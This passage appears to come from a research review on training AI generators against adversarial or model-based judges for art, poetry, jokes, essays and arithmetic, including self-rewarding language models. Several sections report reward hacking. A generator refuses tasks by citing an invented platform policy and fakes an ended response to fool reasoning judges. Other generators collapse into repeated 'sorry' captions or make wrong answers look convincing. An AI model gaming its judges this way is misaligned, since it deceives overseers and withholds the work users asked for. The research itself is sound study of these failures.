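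Packing shows the judge two or more images at once, all real or all generated, and the judge gives the whole group a single verdict. Suppose half of all human paintings are portraits and the generator makes nothing else. By the formula for the best judge, one portrait scores 0.33, which is only mildly suspicious. Four portraits together score 0.06, because four randomly chosen human paintings would all be portraits only one time in 16. Lin and colleagues changed nothing else in the judge or the generator, so packing adds little computation.

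The counts depend heavily on the setup. Metz and colleagues had to shrink their networks to see any benefit from unrolling, because reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without it. Lin and colleagues trained their small networks for longer than Metz and colleagues had, so the fairest comparison for packing is with Lin and colleagues' own standard network. Packing helped in every column of that comparison.

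They also tested packing on celebrity faces and had three people check batches of 1,024 generated images for near-duplicates. Depending on the size of the judge, 42 to 100 percent of batches from the standard network contained at least one near-duplicate pair, compared with 0 to 33 percent with packing. The reviewers judged whether faces were the same and weren't asked which ones they liked, so the collapse experiments update both models but don't measure taste.

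### Creative Adversarial Networks

Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CAN*, applied adversarial training to art and asked people about the results. They argued that an ordinary GAN trained on paintings can only imitate, and they wanted one that would depart from known styles while still making art. They took the idea from the psychologist Colin Martindale, who held that artists must keep adding novelty because audiences get used to what they have seen, but that too much novelty at once puts people off.

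Their judge trained on 75,753 paintings in 25 styles, from the Early Renaissance to Pop Art. It learned to separate human paintings from generated ones and to name the style of each human painting. The generator received one reward when the judge took its picture for human art and another when the judge couldn't place the picture in a style. For each picture, the second part of the generator's loss is

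style loss = − sum over the K styles of [(1/K) × log p + (1 − 1/K) × log(1 − p)]

where p is the probability the judge gives to a style. With 25 styles, the loss is lowest when each gets 4 percent, and it climbs steeply as the judge becomes certain of any one style. This resembles the surprise scoring in Werner and Todd's simulation, except that human paintings continue to define both "art" and the styles throughout training.

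In the first study, 18 online workers looked at pictures one at a time, guessed whether an artist or a computer had made each one, and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 5. In a second study, participants answered questions about novelty, surprise, ambiguity and complexity before guessing.

| Pictures | Judged to be by an artist, study 1 | Liking, study 1 | Judged to be by an artist, study 2 | Liking, study 2 |
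|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative network | 53% | 3.2 | 75% | 3.30 |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 2.8 | 65% | 3.23 |
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% | 3.3 | 85% | 3.38 |
| Paintings from the Art Basel fair | 41% | 2.8 | 48% | 2.95 |

In a third study, 21 people rated the network's pictures as more intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring than both sets of human paintings. In a fourth study, art history students compared the network's pictures with those from a version that learned styles but had no reward for ambiguity. They chose the full network's picture as more novel 59 percent of the time and as more appealing 60 percent.

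The fourth study is the most useful, because the two systems differed mainly in the reward being tested. The comparisons with human art are much weaker, because the human works were a poor sample of contemporary art. Elgammal and colleagues chose 25 works from Art Basel to represent the frontier of painting, but first excluded any with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, the features most likely to show that a person made the work. Six of the 25 date from before 1990, including two from 1956.

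The headline percentages are also fragile. The share of "by an artist" guesses for the same generated pictures rose from 53 to 75 percent when people answered other questions first. In the first study, the ordinary GAN made images of 64 by 64 pixels, while the creative network made images of 256 by 256. Once both worked at the higher resolution, the difference in how much people liked the images shrank from 0.4 points to 0.07. Eighteen people who each rate many pictures also provide much less independent evidence than the number of ratings suggests.

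Elgammal and colleagues also acknowledged that ordinary viewers may have preferred the network's pictures to those from the art fair simply because of old-fashioned taste, and that the pictures may not be very creative. Gallery curators might have ranked the sets in the opposite order, much as the New Yorker editor and the crowd workers disagreed about captions.

This work meets all three conditions for studying drift, but people rated the pictures only after training had finished. The ratings suggest that some online workers liked the pictures about as much as famous abstract paintings, but they can't show whether the gap between the judge and the public grew or shrank during training.

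### Adversarial judges for poems and pictures

Researchers have recently revived the adversarial judge as a source of reward for reinforcement learning, partly to reduce costs. *AdaGen* (2026), which trains an image generator this way, notes that the method needs only a collection of real images, not expensive human preference data.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, applied the idea to writing. They took about 40,000 English poems published by the Poetry Foundation and had GPT-5 write a short prompt to match each one. One language model acted as both generator and judge. It wrote a poem for each prompt, then compared that poem with the human one and either picked the one it judged to be human or declared a tie. The judge earned 1 point for identifying the human poem and 0.5 for a tie, while the generator earned 1 point when the judge picked its poem and 0.6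 for a tie. Every comparison included a human poem, so the judge always had human writing as a reference.

The trained generator, a model with 7 billion parameters, beat the human poem on 25.0 percent of test prompts. The same model trained only to imitate the poems did so on 5.9 percent. GPT-5 judged these comparisons, and no person rated the poems. The gain shows that the poems moved toward what GPT-5 rewards, which may differ from what readers of poetry enjoy.

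On poetry, the rewards of both generator and judge also swung up and down during training, although the score on held-out prompts rose overall. Cai and colleagues say the judge may prefer very different answers at different points in training. They leave open whether the swings reflect the old instability or the fact that a prompt can have several equally good poems in different styles.

They studied the cause more closely in mathematics, where answers can be checked. To keep the judge from forgetting old tricks, they drew half of its training comparisons from a store of the generator's past answers. When they removed this store, the judge's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, apparently because the generator was cycling through patterns that the judge no longer detected. The judge ended up declaring ties by default, and accuracy fell from 41.3 to 35.4 percent. Unrolling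 addresses the same cycling, but it does so by having the generator anticipate the judge's updates.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected human opinions in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 against PickScore, a judge built from people's choices between pictures. Whenever generated images began to outscore a set of reference images on average, the researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained the judge to favor the references. Their comparison system, Flow-GRPO, trained the same generator against a frozen PickScore.

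The two systems ended with almost identical PickScores, 22.78 with the renewed judge and 22.82 with the frozen one, both well above the untrained generator's 21.70. But twelve expert evaluators preferred the images from the renewed-judge system for quality in 70.0 percent of comparisons, a difference that PickScore didn't reflect. Renewing the judge didn't remove every bias, since Mao and colleagues report that training on PickScore still tended to lower image quality compared with the original generator.

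They then replaced PickScore with a small classifier attached to DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and trained only the classifier to distinguish reference images from generated ones. Evaluators preferred the aesthetics of the resulting images to those of the original generator's images 72.4 percent of the time. The reward leveled off within about 1,000 training steps, so a generator and judge trained together can settle fairly quickly.

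This is the best human evidence among the recent adversarial work, but the reference pictures came, unusually, from another image model, Qwen-Image. The generator and judge were therefore moving toward that model's output, which the evaluators happened to like. The evaluators also compared only finished systems, so their choices don't show how the gap with human taste changed during training.

### What a constant anchor leaves untested

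Mao and colleagues also ran a small experiment on how the reference set affects the generator's style. When they changed the set to anime pictures, the generator moved to an anime style, and when they used science-fiction pictures, it moved to a science-fiction style. If a generator and judge trained this way developed strange taste, the reference set would be the first place to look.

GAN failures are therefore good evidence that co-training can be narrow and unstable, but weak evidence that it leads to a settled taste no human shares. A collapsed generator produces too few of the kinds of work people make. When a generator and discriminator cycle, the outputs they favor keep changing as the discriminator learns to tell each kind from the real examples, so the pair doesn't settle on a standard of its own in either case.

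That could happen if engineers replaced the human paintings with the generator's own pictures from the previous round. The best judge would then compare this round's shares with the last round's. Once the generator stopped changing, the judge would score every picture 0.5, and neither model would have anything left to learn, whatever the pictures looked like. Language models that grade their own answers, and loops that turn images into captions and back, are closer to this arrangement than any GAN trained on human work.

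## Jokes optimized against a judge that does not change

When a language model grades its own answers, every update changes both the generator and the judge, making it hard to tell which change caused a bad result. A frozen judge is easier to study because only the generator changes. In the toy model of singers and critics, the generator moved all the way to the frozen judge's mistake. Several recent experiments with humor show what such mistakes look like in real language models.

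### A search for the funniest joke

In 2025 a blogger trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to write jokes that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, would rate as funny as possible. Qwen wrote the jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and GRPO made the higher-scoring jokes more probable. The blogger first asked GPT-4.1 only how funny each joke was on a scale from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept repeating well-known jokes. The blogger then tried two other scoring prompts, a detailed rubric with separate marks for humor and originality, and a request to rate only how funny the joke was while taking originality into account.

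The reward rose under both prompts. With the rubric, Qwen's jokes became absurd, although nobody had asked it for absurdity, and it learned to add "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. With the second prompt, GPT-4.1 gave such high marks to jokes about people being scammed by the devil that the blogger restarted training from an earlier version of the model. The eventual winner begins with a cat and a laser pointer, then moves on to wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks", unionizing mice and a LinkedIn message.

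The only human reactions come from the blogger, who was not amused, and a few readers. That is too little evidence to measure the gap between the judge and human taste, although a larger panel probably wouldn't love the joke about the mice. The readers' tests suggest that the prompt was part of the problem. One reader asked Claude 3.7 to rate the winning joke and got 6 out of 10. After the reader told Claude to expect both good and bad jokes and to be completely honest, the rating fell to 3. But another person tried many prompts, and none reliably got OpenAI's models to rate the blogger's jokes below 7 or 8.

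### Rewarding predicted laughter

*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) cites the blogger's experiment and describes a more controlled one. Larson wanted a model that could be good-humored in ordinary conversation. In training, the generator and a partner model talk while working on an office task, such as sorting a supply closet. The partner sometimes jokes, teases or complains, and the generator only has to reply naturally.

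A third model, GLM-4.5-Air, plays the audience. It continues the conversation as another participant, and the generator earns more when that continuation is likely to begin with laughter. For each reply, the humor score is

humor score = max(L + 18.4, 0) / 18.4

where L is the natural logarithm of the probability of laughter, measured in units called nats. The score is 0 when the probability is about one in 100 million or lower, and 1 when laughter is certain.

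Larson tested this judge by adding "Haha!" to the end of existing replies. L rose by 6.36 nats on average, which multiplies the probability of laughter by about 580. This adds roughly 0.35 to the humor score, more than 20 times the 0.015 improvement Larson had set as the training target. The added laugh might also make replies more amusing to people, but Larson did not test that.

The first fix removed laughter from the generator's replies before they reached the audience model. The partner's laughter still raised the generator's score, by about 0.10 on the turn after a laugh, so Larson then removed laughter from both speakers' messages. Eight cues that had added 5.3 to 7.5 nats, including "lol" and "Haha!", now added almost nothing. But three emoji and the emoticon "xD" were missing from the removal list and still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats.

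Larson planted all of these cues, so they show that the judge could be exploited, not that the generator exploited it. The four missing cues were rare in about 150,000 of the generator's replies, and Larson found no sign that the generator used them strategically. The model card for *jokegen2-1t-rl*, a joke writer trained against a comedy rubric, offers informal evidence, not a measurement, that some generators would exploit such cues. It explains that the rubric forbids laugh signals because the model would otherwise learn to add something like "lmao" to everything.

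Larson also tried to reward surprise directly. A program predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, then used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to check whether the generator's reply was far from the first and closer to the second. This test passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words shuffled. A fluency check then separated the shuffled replies from the real ones perfectly. But a later combination of the two tests also rejected some witty replies and failed further checks, so Larson used neither in training.

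Three training runs of 200 steps each produced little humor, even by the audience model's standard. In the second run, the humor score made up 60 percent of the positive reward but rose by only 0.0032. That gain shrank to 0.0001 when Larson rescored the same conversations with the laughter removed. The final run gained 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target. Meeting the target would have made laughter about 32 percent more likely after each reply, and the final run made it about 18 percent more likely. Two repeat evaluations gave gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086.

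The overall score, which also covers staying on topic and avoiding repetition, rose by 14 percent in the final run. Humor has a small weight in that score, so the humor gain can account for less than half a percentage point of the rise. A rising reward curve for a "humor" model may thus have little to do with humor. Nobody outside the project rated the conversations, so we don't know whether people would have noticed any difference.

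### How well models predict the crowd

Larson also tested a judge trained on human ratings from the New Yorker caption contest. It learned to rank captions it had not seen before, but it tended to rank conversational replies in the opposite order to the audience model. A judge that has learned one kind of humor from people may therefore judge another kind poorly.

Within the caption contest, human ratings help a great deal. The table shows how often the fine-tuned GPT-4o from Zhou and colleagues, untuned models, and the experts chose correctly, as a percentage. The easier pairs set a top-ten caption against one ranked about 1,000th, and the closer pairs set one ranked about 30th against one ranked about 300th. The experts judged a smaller sample of the same contests.

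| Judge | Easier pairs | Closer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4 | 51.1 |
| o3 | 67.0 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on crowd choices | 84.7 | 63.0 |
| Average of five experts | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Best expert | 85.3 | 68.0 |

The fine-tuned model scored 84.7 percent in the published version of the study and 82 percent in an earlier draft. Prompting a model to imitate particular people's taste was much less effective. GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent with no persona and between 70 and 77 percent with eleven personas, and asking it to judge like the New Yorker's audience did not help.

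These results also help explain the blogger's experiment, which used GPT-4.1 as its judge. GRPO compares jokes that the same generator wrote for the same prompt, and these are often close in quality. On the closer caption pairs, GPT-4.1 did little better than guessing. If it judges jokes no better, much of what Qwen learned would have come from GPT-4.1's quirks. *HumorRank* also found that no model judge was reliable for humor by default. Some tended to give particular scores when rating jokes one at a time, and others favored jokes from their own model family when comparing pairs.

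The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to find what is odd in a cartoon, work out how a caption makes sense of it, and then choose the caption the crowd preferred. It scored 76.1 percent on a similar ranking test, higher than non-experts and every other model they tried, including o3.

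### A caption writer that learned to apologize

A judge trained on human ratings can still fail once a generator trains against it. For the master's thesis *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) trained a judge on ratings of New Yorker cartoon captions and froze it. On cartoons it had not seen, the judge picked the crowd's favorite caption in 65 percent of pairs. Its scores also depended on irrelevant features. Some captions in the data included the writer's name after an @ sign, and deleting the sign and the name raised a caption's score 70 percent of the time.

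The generator, a 4-billion-parameter model, first learned to imitate the highest-rated tenth of human captions. Lange then trained it against the judge, and in some runs added a reward for captions that were surprising but still relevant to the cartoon. The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the generator.

After 1,500 steps at a very low learning rate, the judge's average score was about the same, and more than 70 percent of the captions were identical to those the generator had written before reinforcement learning. At a learning rate 100 times higher, the score rose from 0.85 to 1.09 in the run that rewarded only the judge's verdict, but the generator wrote the same caption for all 44 test cartoons. Different runs settled on different strings, such as "sorry" repeated 44 times or "myth" over and over. The judge scored these strings above the original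 captions. When the reward for surprise and relevance was added, this collapse occurred at a lower learning rate.

Lange tried to repair the judge by adding nonsense captions, each with a humor score of zero, to its training data. The judge learned to recognize these examples almost perfectly but still scored the repeated "sorry" above normal captions, so examples chosen in advance may not cover the nonsense a generator finds. The judge's accuracy on human captions also fell from 81 to 62 percent.

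In the same experiment, 46 people each ranked three captions for 20 cartoons: one by a person, one by the generator before reinforcement learning and one by the generator after it. They strongly preferred the human captions and did not rank the trained generator's captions above those of its earlier version. But the frozen judge chose the generators' captions over human ones in about 60 percent of comparisons, so the judge–human gap was large. The study is weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because the trained generator came from a run with the low learning rate and had barely changed, and nobody ranked the collapsed captions.

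This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, who trained a larger caption writer against a judge of the same kind and found that its score rose but its win rate did not. Lange's judge was weaker than the best available, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o might have stayed reliable for longer. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their model to train joke writers but did not try it.

### Judges that reason before scoring

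One possible remedy is a judge that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with ones that score immediately, using general requests with no answer key, including essays. Instead of people, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, provided the "gold standard" scores from 0 to 9, and smaller models learned to predict them. Liu and colleagues then froze these smaller judges and trained three generators against them for up to 1,200 steps.

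By the end of training, every generator with a non-reasoning judge was gaming it. The judge's scores kept rising, most of them to the maximum of 9, while the gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the original generator did not prevent it either.

Generators trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters learned to fool the gold standard too. Their gold-standard scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly, so the reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem until Liu and colleagues read the answers.

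In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The generator refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added a line pretending that the response had ended, praised its own refusal and invented a policy banning the exact request. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers that Liu and colleagues checked. They rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to rule out this trick, without success.

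The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in training. On the creative writing section of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose this generator's answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 percent of the time, which put the generator ahead of the much stronger Gemini 2.5. The other two generators did worse on that benchmark.

The reasoning judges had learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the generators fooled those judges but not the gold standard. The judges that imitated its reasoning had probably learned its weaknesses too, so the same tricks fooled both. Checking a judge against a related model may therefore miss flaws that the two share.

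An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted these results. Liu and colleagues gave one non-reasoning judge scoring criteria that the gold standard had written for each request. On a fixed set of answers, this judge agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the best reasoning judge did (0.897 against 0.893 on Krippendorff's alpha), yet generators trained against it gamed it as they did the other non-reasoning judges. Likewise, 85 percent accuracy on human captions may be a poor guide to how a humor judge would hold up in training.

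### What co-training would have to add

The judges in these experiments never changed, yet the generators produced snack portals, repeated apologies and invented policies. A flawed judge and a generator that trains hard enough against it are enough to produce alien output. Equally strange output from a co-trained pair therefore does not by itself show that co-training caused it.

Training against a frozen judge cannot change the standard itself, because the judge's scores for any fixed set of jokes stay the same, apart from random variation. Its average accuracy may still fall as the generator produces more jokes that it misjudges. Under co-training, the judge's scores for the same jokes can change too, so it may stop agreeing with people about an old joke on which they once agreed.

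A direct test would start two runs from the same generator and judge, then freeze the judge in one and update it in the other. The same people would rate new jokes from both runs at regular intervals, along with a fixed set of old jokes. Co-training would have added to the drift if the updated judge came to agree less with people about the old jokes, or if its generator ended up further from their taste than the generator with the frozen judge. Updating the judge could instead bring the generator closer to human taste, as it did for Mao and colleagues, whose evaluators preferred images from a generator trained with a renewed judge. Their judge, however, had reference images to learn from.

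## Language models that grade their own answers

In self-rewarding training, one language model is both generator and judge, so every update can change both its answers and its verdicts. Yuan, Pang and colleagues proposed the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), reasoning that a frozen judge trained on human choices is limited by the quality of those choices, while a judge that keeps learning might surpass them. This makes sense for mathematics, where people can be wrong, but less sense for jokes, because a judge that disagrees with an audience about what the audience finds funny is mistaken.

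### Three rounds of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta that could continue text but had not learned to follow requests. In the first round, they trained it on 3,200 requests with answers written by people, and on 1,630 examples of grading. An early version of the model wrote the grades, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as human raters had.

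The next two rounds used no new human data. For each new request, the model wrote four answers and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). The first-round model produced 3,964 pairs to train the second-round model, which produced 6,942 pairs to train the third. Neither round trained the model directly on grading, but its grading could still change because the same weights produced both the answers and the grades.

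The grading instructions suited practical requests better than poems or jokes, since an answer earned its fourth point partly for being "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". The loop also relied on two other models. A fixed model wrote the requests, and Claude 2, another company's model, compared saved versions to help decide when to stop training.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
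|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Writing score, out of 10 | 9.10 | 9.10 | 9.58 |
| Role-play score, out of 10 | 7.65 | 8.00 | 8.73 |

These figures set the pattern for later work, though all the models involved are long out of date. GPT-4 judged the comparisons behind the win rates and scored the writing and role-play. The answers more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to favor long answers, so some of the gain may reflect padding. The writing score did not change in the second round and rose by about half a point in the third.

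The researchers themselves compared answers to only 50 requests, without knowing which model had written them. They judged later rounds to be better, which matched GPT-4's ratings. Literature, writing and communication made up just 39 of the 805 requests in the win-rate benchmark, so even a larger human check would mostly have measured helpfulness.

The rise in judging accuracy is some evidence against drift. But the test used a fixed set of answers written by people, so it shows only that the model could still rank those answers. It can't show how well the third-round model graded its own answers, which were much longer.

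### Training the judge as well

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues had a model not only answer prompts and grade its answers, but also compare two of its gradings of the same answer and pick the one it judged more accurate. These choices were used to train its grading. To discourage padding, when several answers had similar grades, they treated the shortest as the winner and the longest as the loser.

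The experiment started from Llama 3 8B and ran for four rounds, with grading practice in the first two. The length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for self-rewarding with the same length rule. Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so longer answers don't explain all the gains from self-rewarding, at least when GPT-4 is the judge.

The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2 percent before the first round to 66.6 percent after the second, then fell to 63.0 percent after the fourth, even though the win rate rose in every round. Between the second and fourth rounds, its agreement with GPT-4 on a different set of answers went up, as we would expect if the model were moving toward GPT-4's taste and away from people's. But the human test covered only 190 requests, so a change of a few points could be chance. Wu and colleagues suggest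 that the judge had adapted to model-written answers and become worse at ranking human ones.

The judge's standard also shifted in their experiment. When successive judges graded answers from the same starting model, the average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The answers had not improved, so the judge had become more generous. The new third job probably caused this, because by the second round the model picked the higher of two different grades 97.7 percent of the time. Generous grading doesn't by itself change which answer wins, but it leaves little room at the top of the scale to tell good answers apart.

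*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) adjusts how much a model learns from its own rankings of answers. Both the current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers. Where the rankings disagree, training gives some weight to the opposite preference, so the model learns less from doubtful pairs. This helps when the rankings differ because the answers are about equally good. It can't correct a bias that both versions share, such as a bias toward puns that the model had from the start.

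### When the loop stops learning

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined why self-rewarding slows down. Over four rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate rose to 11.0, 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7 percent, while the quality gap between its winning and losing answers shrank ninefold. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers throughout, so the gap did not shrink as a result of the trained model becoming a more generous judge.

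DPO learns from the contrast between winners and losers. For each pair, its update is proportional to

β × (1 − s) × (change that makes the winner likelier − change that makes the loser likelier)

where β is a fixed setting and s, between 0 and 1, is higher when the model already favors the winner more than its reference copy does. Suppose the winning and losing jokes differ only in their last word. The two changes are then identical for every earlier word and cancel, so the model learns only about the last word. Wang, Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this: as the model's internal representations of the two answers approach each other, the update shrinks toward zero.

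A related failure had appeared in the original experiments. When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, the model gave nearly every answer a 4. Most pairs tied, so a round produced only 541 usable pairs.

In each round of the 2025 remedy, the current model grades its own answers and the first model's, and the first model's worst answer becomes the loser if it has the lowest grade. The researchers also train a temporary "future" model, whose best answers can replace the current winners. Two of these rounds took about as much computation as four ordinary ones and reached a win rate of 29.44 percent, compared with 19.69 percent for ordinary self-rewarding.

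Most of the benefit came from the old answers. Four rounds without the future model reached 29.06 percent. The gain depended on the starting model and was almost 18 points for Qwen2.5 7B but less than one point for Llama 3.1 70B.

A loop can stall, meaning it stops learning, or drift, meaning it moves away from human taste. The toy generator and judge described earlier did both, because they settled at 0.75 when people preferred 0. The version that rewarded novelty drifted but never stalled. A loop could also stall because every joke it wrote was already as funny as people could want. The gap between winners and losers shrinks in both kinds of stall, so telling them apart requires human ratings.

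A remedy for stalling may not prevent drift. Later rounds can't alter the first model's answers, but those answers only show the model what to avoid. The current model still chooses the winners, so if it has come to prefer absurd jokes, a sharper contrast between winning and losing answers will push it toward absurdity faster.

### A proof of convergence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for why these loops improve instead of collapsing. In their model, the reward for answer y to request x in round t is

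reward = log π_t(y | x)

where π_t(y | x) is the probability that the current model writes that answer. This judge is simpler than the one Yuan and colleagues used. A model that writes out grades could give a joke full marks and still be very unlikely to tell it. With this reward, the judge's favorite joke is always the one the generator is most likely to write, so the two agree from the start.

Fu and colleagues measure the model's confidence with a condition number:

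κ_t = average over requests of 1 / (probability of the model's favorite answer)

A request counts as 2 in this average if the model has a 50 percent chance of giving its favorite answer, and as 100 if the chance is 1 percent. The lowest possible average is 1, for a model that always gives its favorite answer.

Their main theorem limits the share of requests on which the final model gives its favorite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. After T rounds with n comparisons each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

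(1 / (γ × δ × √n)) × (1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2))

Here c is the lowest probability that any favorite answer has in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favorite and its runner-up. The starting model's condition number, κ₀, appears only in the last term, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

If n is 10,000, c is 0.01 and κ₀ is 50, then √(nc) is 10, and each extra round divides the last term by √11, or about 3.3. The term is 7.1 after one round, 2.1 after two, 0.64 after three and 0.06 after five. The other term, 1/√c, stays at 10.

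The term that shrinks was never the larger one, so the result is weaker than it looks. Because c is the minimum over every round, including the start, √κ₀ can't exceed 1/√c. If the starting model is very unsure about even one request, the permanent term is large. Extra rounds can't remove that term, but more comparisons per round reduce the whole bound.

In a small case with unlimited data, each round raises every answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1, where β is the penalty for moving away from the previous round's model. If β is 1, each round squares the probabilities before rescaling them.

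In this example, the model knows three jokes. The last two columns use invented audiences with opposite tastes. In the first audience, 30, 50 and 80 percent of people like jokes A, B and C, respectively, and in the second, 80, 50 and 30 percent do.

| Round | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Condition number | Approval, first audience | Approval, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 2.00 | 46% | 61% |
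| 1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 1.52 | 40% | 68% |
| 2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 1.16 | 33% | 76% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.02 | 30% | 79% |

The model converges on joke A in the same way for both audiences because the calculation uses neither audience's approval. Its condition number improves at the same rate whether approval falls from 46 to 30 percent or rises from 61 to 79 percent. The model's favorite joke never changes, since squaring the probabilities keeps them in the same order. With limited data, errors could change the favorite, but nothing would make those errors favor the jokes people like.

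The theorem therefore proves that the model converges to confidence in its own top-ranked answer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They describe the later rounds as efficient learning, but the proof measures performance by the probability the model itself assigns to an answer.

Linking this to human approval also requires assuming that people like the model's favorite answers better than its typical ones. If the final model gives its favorite answer at least a 95 percent chance on 90 percent of requests, its average approval must be within 15 percentage points of the average approval of its favorites. The theorem can guarantee a smaller margin, but measuring how much people like the favorites requires human ratings.

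The assumption is plausible for some reasoning problems, where a capable model's most probable answer is often correct. Fu and colleagues cite work in which this kind of reward worked better than trained judges on reasoning tasks. The assumption is much more doubtful for humor and metaphor, because the most probable answer may be the most familiar one. When researchers asked language models for metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and this reward would make that comparison even more common. A model that perfectly met the theorem's standard would give the same joke every time it received the same request, which is mode collapse.

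### Essays that the judge liked more than people did

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between a model's grades for its own writing and the judgments of human readers. GPT-3.5 graded each of 23 college application essays from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, then, in a separate role, rewrote the essay using that advice. Each essay went through five edits under each of four settings, which gave 92 sequences of drafts.

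The researchers hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to grade the same drafts with the same instructions. Three people graded each draft, and nobody saw two versions of one essay.

The model and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. As the edits continued, the model's scores rose well above the humans' and stayed high, while the human scores fell at the last edit. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human scores leveled off after one edit or later declined. The self-grading loop was therefore much more useful for grammar and punctuation, which have the clearest rules, than for qualities that depend on taste.

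One published example shows the kind of edit that raised the model's scores. A student had written about failing to get a speaking team to turn up for practice, and ended with a small joke about reaching the top three after all. The first edit mostly swapped words and cut the blunt sentence "I had failed as a leader", and the style score rose from 5 to 7. The second edit described the wind as howling "relentlessly" and added two sentences about trust and collaboration after the joke. The style score rose to 8 and the depth score from 7 to 9. The third edit left the text unchanged, but the score for detail fell from 9 to 7, so some of the score changes were noise.

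The gap depended on how many earlier drafts the writer and judge were given, so using the same model for both roles does not fully explain it. When GPT-3.5 graded each draft without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap appeared when both roles were given the same number of earlier drafts, and it grew when that number rose from one to three. When one role was given more drafts than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the instructions in the same way.

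GPT-4 also overrated its edits, but it did better, and human scores rose toward the end. Both models are now old, and stronger ones may have a smaller gap between their own scores and human scores.

This experiment has essays and human ratings but no training, so only the model's input text changed. It shows that a writer and judge can come to disagree with human readers within five edits, even without the weight changes that could make the disagreement permanent.

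### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did update the model, but on school arithmetic, which is not a matter of taste. Arithmetic is useful here because anyone can check the answers. A small model, Qwen3 4B, answered word problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. The model was told to skip its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

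After two rounds, the share of answers that passed the judge had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but accuracy on the same 1,319 test problems had stayed at about 0.20.

At the start, the judge passed far more answers than were correct. Out of every 1,000 answers, about 209 were correct and 791 were wrong. The judge passed 716, including 201 of the correct answers and 515 of the wrong ones. Because nearly all the correct answers were already passing, the pass rate could not rise much further unless more answers were correct or the judge accepted more wrong ones.

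The model had learned to make errors that looked right to several judges, so a more lenient judge cannot be the whole explanation. On a smaller sample, Zhou tested the wrong answers on the original judge, frozen before training, and the share it accepted rose from 65 to 89 percent. The share also rose for judges from other companies, from 76 to 92 percent for Google's Gemma and from 48 to 57 percent for Meta's Llama. Adding more judges of the same kind would therefore be a weak defense.

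When Zhou used the true answers to choose the winners and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy did not widen, so DPO did not cause the failure either. With Gemma as both generator and judge, the failure occurred in three of five runs, where the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy. The pass rate did not rise in the other two.

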